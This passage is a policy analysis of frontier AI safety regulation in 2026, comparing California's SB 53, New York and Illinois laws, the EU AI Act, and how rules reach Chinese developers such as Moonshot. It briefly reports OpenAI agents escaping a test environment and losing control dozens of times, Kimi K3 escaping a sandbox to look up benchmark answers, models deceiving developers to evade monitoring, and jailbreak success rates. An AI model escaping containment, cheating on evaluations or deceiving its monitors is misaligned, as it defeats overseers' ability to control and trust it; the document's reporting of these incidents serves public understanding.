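The threshold of 10²⁶ is the number of calculations used in training. Brookings estimated in 2025 that five to eight companies fell under the law, including Microsoft and the four that Wiener's office named. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has fewer duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to the larger developers, so it is unclear what happens to a smaller one that ignores these duties.

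Publishing a framework was the most firmly established practice. Risk assessments for each release were less clearly established. Leading developers usually publish long documents about their new models, but the California legislature found the industry's reporting inconsistent. The 2023 White House commitments already included a promise to tell governments about dangers, but they set no deadline and did not define which dangers companies had to report.

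Some of the entries marked as new also offer less than they appear to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law and so offers little protection to someone reporting a danger that violates no law.

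The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out technical standards. But a minimum standard for guarding model weights would be easier to specify than a standard for testing alignment, and the states only required companies to describe how they protect their weights. Wang and colleagues found less evidence that companies were keeping their White House promises on weight security than on any other area.

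The three states' laws have become something of a national standard, since a developer can hardly follow one safety policy in California and another in Illinois. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft bill that would make the states' approach federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

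### A framework that its author can rewrite

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. None of the three laws requires this. The promise can still bind a company indirectly if the company puts it in its framework, because the company must then follow the framework. But the company decides whether to include the promise and whether to keep it there.

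SB 53 requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois copied the rule. SB 53 doesn't require the company to give notice before the change or get the state's approval, and it sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that can help someone make a biological weapon until a certain filter works. Tests show that its new model can do this, and the filter isn't ready. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and could owe up to $1 million. It can instead change the framework to accept a weaker filter, release the model, and explain the change within a month. On a literal reading of the law, it could even release the model before publishing the change. A court might not accept that, because the framework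 on the company's website would still forbid the release.

The closest real case is Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published its new policy and explained the change at length, which is all the clause would have required.

The clause may not have applied. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe the policy containing the pause as voluntary. OpenAI also has two documents, its older Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework written for regulators. If only the compliance document counts, a company can put its most demanding promises in the other document and break them without penalty under SB 53. The attorney general could argue that both count, since the statute defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing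 catastrophic risk.

The law therefore makes it riskier for a company to break a promise secretly, but hardly any harder to withdraw it openly. It may also discourage precise promises. The attorney general can check whether a company kept a commitment to rate every model on a fixed scale, but not whether it kept one to "consider appropriate measures", so companies' lawyers will presumably prefer the vaguer wording.

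SB 53 does limit this kind of retreat. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight, so a company can't drop a subject it finds awkward. The law also bars a company from making materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York has gone slightly further by giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to add reporting and publication requirements.

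Still, the lead-solder ban differed in that canners could not have complied in 1995 by publishing a new definition of lead solder.

Anthropic's argument for SB 53 holds up fairly well despite this, because it was about disclosure. After the law took effect, Anthropic promised to publish more about its risks while promising less about when it would stop. This is roughly what one would expect if a law protects disclosure, but not restraint, from competition. However, Anthropic is only one company, and it might have published the extra reports without the law.

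### Breaches alleged in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

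The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made a clearer complaint in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that it alleged at least three violations during the year. The governance framework OpenAI published in May commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning a tier to any of them.

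OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements. That might be a good answer for hacking, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for that danger and published the result. It is a much weaker answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. OpenAI had reason to consider that risk, because its agents had escaped from a test environment that same summer.

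The complaint shows that under the law, an outsider can spot missing ratings without access to OpenAI's computers. But if OpenAI had published a tier for every category, an outsider would have had no comparable way to tell whether the tiers were right. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the arrangement to Forlini: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project could do no more than publicise its findings. Even if a court found that all three releases broke the law and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay only $3 million. A $1 million penalty equals less than 18 hours of sales for the smallest company that the penalties cover, with revenue just over $500 million a year, and OpenAI is far larger. The financial penalty probably matters less to these companies than an official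 finding that they ignored their own safety policy.

SB 53 did even less about the attack on Hugging Face in July. California officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Wiener had said in a press release that companies would have to report "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" within 15 days, but the enacted text is much narrower. It covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and a cyberattack only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

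The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois use the same definitions. Their 72-hour deadline is about a fifth as long as California's, but it would not have made OpenAI report an attack that fell outside the definition.

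Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047. He has a point about liability, which would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to secure its tests. But the bill may not have covered this attack, since it too focused on critical harms.

### Suing under older laws

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has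 tested these claims yet.

The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 provides for a civil penalty when a company violates its framework or fails to file a report, while the older laws also let the state ask a judge to order a company to change how it operates. Such an order could be worth far more than $1 million. SB 53 was written to leave the older laws intact, so its duties add to any that other laws impose.

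Part of the complaint treats broken safety promises as deception, an approach the Federal Trade Commission might also take. The state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, companies might respond by keeping their safety promises or by making fewer of them.

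The subpoena dispute also suggests what a better reporting rule would achieve, since California had to investigate to learn about incidents that the law could have required a company to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things the state still has to fix. It defends the law as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence for later rules. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may be inclined to trust developers, but they also want California to get better at checking developers' claims.

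Gathering evidence first was sensible for a technology that nobody understood well in 2025. But the law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which was the kind of evidence that later legislators would need.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The audit is the main duty in these laws that goes beyond established practice. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a significant step further than other states had gone, and Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in California or New York. Some developers had invited outsiders to test their models, but on the developers' own terms. None was legally required to let an auditor check every year whether it was following its own rules.

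From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

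Such an auditor would probably have caught OpenAI's missing risk tiers, since its main job is to compare a company's framework with what the company did. The audit would reveal less about whether the framework was strict enough, because it measures compliance with the Illinois law, and a company with a weak framework can still comply fully.

Illinois has improved on the outside certification that did little for Responsible Care. The auditor must look for specific failures to comply instead of just confirming that a management system exists, and the public can see at least part of the report. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually hope to be hired again the next year.

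Here too, the law came before the promise. Illinois enacted its audit rule in July 2026, nearly twelve weeks before the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment at the White House agreed to independent assessments. SB 1047 had already included annual audits in 2024. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The company called this a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

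OpenAI may have changed its mind because it expected an audit rule anyway and preferred this one. The delay until 2028 also makes the rule easier to accept. It gives developers time to prepare, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about two months of each other, so developers may release several generations of models before the first audit. The audits may never happen if Congress overrides the state laws before then.

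### Europe started with the duty

The European Union wrote binding duties first and then invited companies to sign a voluntary code on how to meet them. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose such risks, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

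The Act gives few details of what this involves, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the Act. Much of its safety chapter will be familiar to companies that already had a framework, because it requires signatories to write one, set risk levels and test their models against those levels. The EU therefore also borrowed from voluntary practice, but tied it to a legal duty that companies could not change.

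OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required.

Meta refused to sign the European code, but it still has to obey the AI Act and must find another way to persuade the regulator that it does. By contrast, an American company that stayed out of the 2023 White House commitments took on no new obligations. Meta gave SB 53 soft support while declining the European code, which fits the general pattern that companies prefer rules they can write themselves.

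The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, while the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

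A developer in Europe can still revise its safety framework, but if it weakens a safeguard and leaves a serious risk in place, it may break the Act, even if it explains the change well. The American laws lack this protection. It depends, however, on regulators who are willing to overrule a company's judgement about its own model, and they may hesitate when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's often were.

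The European system is weaker on public disclosure. Companies give their detailed safety plans privately to the regulator, as Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out, whereas California's disclosures are less detailed but public. The Midas Project could spot OpenAI's missing ratings because the framework and the model reports were both public. In Europe, an outside group would have had much less to compare, and the regulator might have been the only one able to notice.

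## Developers abroad and whether a rule can reach them

The European and American laws both cover foreign developers on paper, but they are harder to enforce than the ban on lead-soldered cans. Inspectors could test one can and hold the whole shipment at the port, whereas a foreign AI model can reach an American user without passing a similar check. The user may connect to a service that the developer runs abroad, use a foreign model that an American cloud company runs on its own servers, or download the model's weights and run them privately. Most of the argument is about Chinese developers, who are the closest foreign rivals and often publish their weights.

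### A service on a foreign server

When someone in Ohio uses an app from Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, Moonshot's service answers their questions. Moonshot is therefore the obvious party to hold responsible, but a regulator can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country. The regulator has more power over app stores, payment companies and network operators. In January 2025 the app of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores while Italy's data protection authority was questioning the company. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

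China itself comes closest to having a border check. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked for violations, and the country already filters much of the foreign internet. The United States has no such filter, and building one would raise objections unrelated to AI.

Inspectors could open an account and test a foreign developer's model as any customer can, which would show whether it refuses to write malware that day. But they couldn't see how the developer had tested it, and the developer could switch to another model overnight, so a passed test would tell them less than a lead-free seam on an imported can. A ban on the model would keep out casual users, but determined ones can disguise their location or buy access through a reseller in another country.

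### A Chinese model on an American server

Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. This arrangement keeps customers' data out of China but doesn't change how the model behaves. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

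Of the routes by which a foreign model can reach American users, hosting by a cloud company is the most like importing goods through a port. The company has a US address and a business that penalties could hurt. The model's weights are a fixed set of files, so a regulator could test one copy and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that another is identical. The host can also add filters, watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

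The White House once considered using this power, according to *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (Yu, 2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. The order it discussed would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for incidents. Some officials feared that excessive regulation would hold back innovation, and the plan did not go ahead. Nobody can guarantee the security of a large model, so the order would probably have amounted to a ban. Hosts could more easily comply with a duty to run specified tests and report the results.

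A ban on hosting would be hard to apply to models that American companies have adapted. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses. Retraining changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches. A regulator would have to find out about the original model and decide how much retraining makes it a new one.

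In November 2026, the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, which would partly address this problem. It wanted to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would help a regulator find the models, but disclosure alone would not show whether they were safe, just as labeling a can as Latvian would not show whether its seam contained lead.

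### Downloaded weights

Once many people have copied a model's weights, the developer is much less able to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Only the person running the model can then control it, and that person may be the one misusing it. A government could impose legal duties on websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, but users could get the same files from a site in another country or from each other.

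The best time to check an open-weight model is before its weights are released, and Moonshot has twice left time for this. It offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). With the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot left up to 12 days between launching the service and releasing the weights. Governments can therefore examine an open-weight model before it spreads, at least when the developer offers it as a service first. But the two agencies could not have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights, which only the Chinese government had the power to do.

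Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an American ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would still affect large companies, which have lawyers and auditors and generally obey the law. It would not reach criminals with their own copies, or anyone abroad who used a banned model to attack American networks. A ban therefore makes more sense as a way to keep American businesses from becoming dependent on Chinese technology, which is a concern of some officials, than as a way to prevent misuse.

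### Would the current laws apply to Moonshot?

Moonshot probably falls below both thresholds in the three American state laws, 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, its 2025 model, used 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth or so of the states' threshold.

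Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. If it uses the same share of its parameters as K2 and was trained on twice as much text (both guesses), its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the threshold. K3.1 Pro had much more training on top of K3's, but its total would need to be several times K3's to reach the threshold.

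Moonshot would probably fall below the revenue threshold too. The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, and in 2025 Moonshot was a start-up with far less than $500 million in sales. Alibaba's revenue is more than 200 times the threshold, but training the largest open-weight model in its 2025 Qwen3 series took only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. The thresholds exempt small American firms, as legislators intended, but may also exempt the foreign developers that large American firms worry about most.

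The European law fits Moonshot better because it covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is. K3's estimated training compute is above the law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. Foreign developers of such models must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the regulator a point of contact. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million.

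A developer might try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. So the EU can reach a developer that sells in Europe or, if the developer doesn't, a business that uses its model there. But if the Commission demands that a developer withdraw a model, the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

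### What Chinese developers already do

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had binding duties since August 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard also sets pass marks, which no American state has done. Companies need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

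Many of these tests concern politics. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model that writes malware on request could still pass. The rules also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover weights that Moonshot publishes for foreigners.

Since September 2025, China has also required services to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both openly and with hidden data in the file, and required online platforms to check for the hidden data. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised something similar for sound and images, but only voluntarily.

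In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed voluntary safety commitments, organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry group with official backing. They promised to red-team their models, be more open about them, and protect data and infrastructure. The text resembles the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones because it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop.

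Zhipu had also signed in Seoul, but Chinese companies have generally published much less than American ones about danger thresholds and how they test for them. The most detailed Chinese framework came from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", where a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines" that a model should not cross, but companies don't have to follow it.

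Chinese safeguards have mostly performed poorly in comparative tests. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, just as they could test a can for lead.

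In 2026 tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to attack software and networks. The tests don't show whether K3's safeguards work better or worse than those of the American models, because the testers had switched the American safeguards off to measure the most those models could do. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. This was worrying, though much less serious than what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

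### The hacking skills Moonshot removed

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

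Moonshot apparently did this voluntarily, even though it reduced performance somewhat. It was also a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model. A user can remove a model's tendency to refuse, but has to find the data and retrain the model to add knowledge it never learned.

The safeguard was still modest. The earlier K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the filtered model is far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and much of hacking is coding. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, slightly above the filtered Kimi but below what the unfiltered version would have scored.

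That fits Moonshot's stated aim, which is not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But if rivals release models that are better at hacking, the frontier advances, and Moonshot can release a better one too without abandoning its aim. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

### How far behind the foreign models are

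*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model reached its score. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its overall score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

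Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. These figures cover open-weight models from any country, not only China.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but by 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private ones probably better measure ability on unfamiliar work. All these comparisons also leave out models that American companies haven't released.

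The gap in hacking was much wider in July. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most capable models used an average of 20 flaws to run code of their own choosing, which is the most serious kind of exploit. Kimi K3 couldn't do this with any of them. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already break into a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it initial access.

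### Learning from a rival's answers

The gap may be small partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice spreading from universities into industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation appeals to developers because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

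Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, isn't illegal, and developers outside China do it too. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to train competitors. Distillation can't transfer everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs advanced chips. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

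American firms have started to defend themselves. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit the record of a conversation. Such edits can be used to extract a model's reasoning. American developers such as Anysphere also borrow from Chinese ones by building products on their open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

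Distillation weakens rules based on computing power. The state laws count the operations used to train a model, but not those used to train the model it learned from. A developer could stay well below 10²⁶ operations while distilling a rival's model that used far more.

### Two conclusions from the same competitor

Opponents of binding rules argue that slowing American developers would let Chinese ones catch up and would send customers to models with weaker safeguards. The worry about losing customers is realistic. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably shop around more than most, but cheap models that perform well enough clearly attract American businesses.

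How much a rule would slow a developer depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident barely reduces a developer's lead. The 45 days of government access before release in Senator Warner's bill would equal most of Kimi's 64-day lag, but developers could do much of their own testing during those weeks, so the real delay would be shorter. The argument from foreign competition is strongest against a rule that stopped development until someone solved a hard safety problem, because that could use up the whole lead.

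If Chinese models keep up mainly through distillation of American models, their progress depends partly on American progress, and a rule that slowed American developers would slow Chinese developers too. Officials who believe this should worry less that a domestic rule would hand the lead to China. If engineering and algorithms matter more, Chinese developers could keep advancing and overtake American ones.

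The same competition can also make American firms want rules that apply to everyone. A company that pays for heavy monitoring, as OpenAI does, doesn't want to compete with a cheap, unmonitored model. It would gain from a rule on American hosts that required the same tests for every model, wherever it came from.

Yu reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused the leading closed-model companies of trying to use the government to get rid of open competitors. A source close to the administration said that some leading American developers or their supporters proposed new restrictions on open models every three to five months. Such conduct looks more like Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did.

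One way to judge a proposed rule is to ask whether a safe Chinese model could meet it. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks is fair if American models face it too, but a ban by nationality would protect American sellers even from a harmless competitor. Some rules that sound neutral would have a similar effect. For example, a duty to monitor every user would rule out open-weight models altogether, because no developer can monitor everyone who runs the weights on their own computer.

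A ban on Chinese open models also faces much more domestic opposition than the can ban did. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia and other technology companies objected when the White House considered such a ban in August 2026. Users have reason to object too, because the United States has few alternatives that are as cheap and easy to use. Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

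The federal government's voluntary tests leave out foreign models, whereas the can ban almost entirely affected imports. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework the White House showed to developers in August exempts open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with leading hacking abilities are due for testing before release, although open models might be tested later if they made a breakthrough.

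### Chips, government purchasing and the Manchester Compact

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it announced further limits. This is a bit like refusing to sell tinplate to a foreign cannery. Such restrictions make production harder, but they affect a careful developer as much as a careless one and give neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

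Some chips also get past the controls. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and AsiaOne reports that cases of chip smuggling have gone unpunished. Distillation lets developers get more from the chips they have. Kimi's 64-day lag suggests that the controls haven't kept Chinese developers far behind, though the lag might be shorter without them. The controls help safety mainly indirectly, because an American developer with a longer lead can more easily delay a risky model.

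A stronger measure would be to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. Some officials have considered using the list to require American companies to get a licence for the developers' technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding the firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Blacklisting developers could upset trade negotiations, whereas the FDA could refuse a shipment of canned sardines without that risk.

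Procurement bans are easier to enforce because the government is the customer. It can require suppliers to name the models they use and refuse to pay those that use a banned one. But agencies have to check which models they are using. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused its developer of copying Anthropic's technology. A procurement ban also doesn't cover private users, though it may affect them if a contractor would rather not maintain separate systems for the government and everyone else.

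Britain is trying to reach developers through their governments. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
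- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

China belongs to the G20, so the compact could cover both Moonshot and its American rivals. The compact is also the only one of these measures that could lead to a safety check on Chinese weights before publication, while Beijing still has power over Moonshot's release. Beijing has shown some interest in using such power. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. A general-purpose model like Kimi can generate malware and find flaws without being sold for either purpose, and it is unclear whether the final rules will treat publishing such a model as an export.

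The compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards for governments to discuss, and the G20 works by consensus and can't punish a member that ignores an agreement. American and Chinese officials have had difficulty even with the narrower subject of distillation. When they discussed it in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

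Waiting for an international agreement could also delay laws at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek one before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave countries a strong reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Burnham's four aims include no such penalty, and it is hard to see how one would work for a model that people can download for free.
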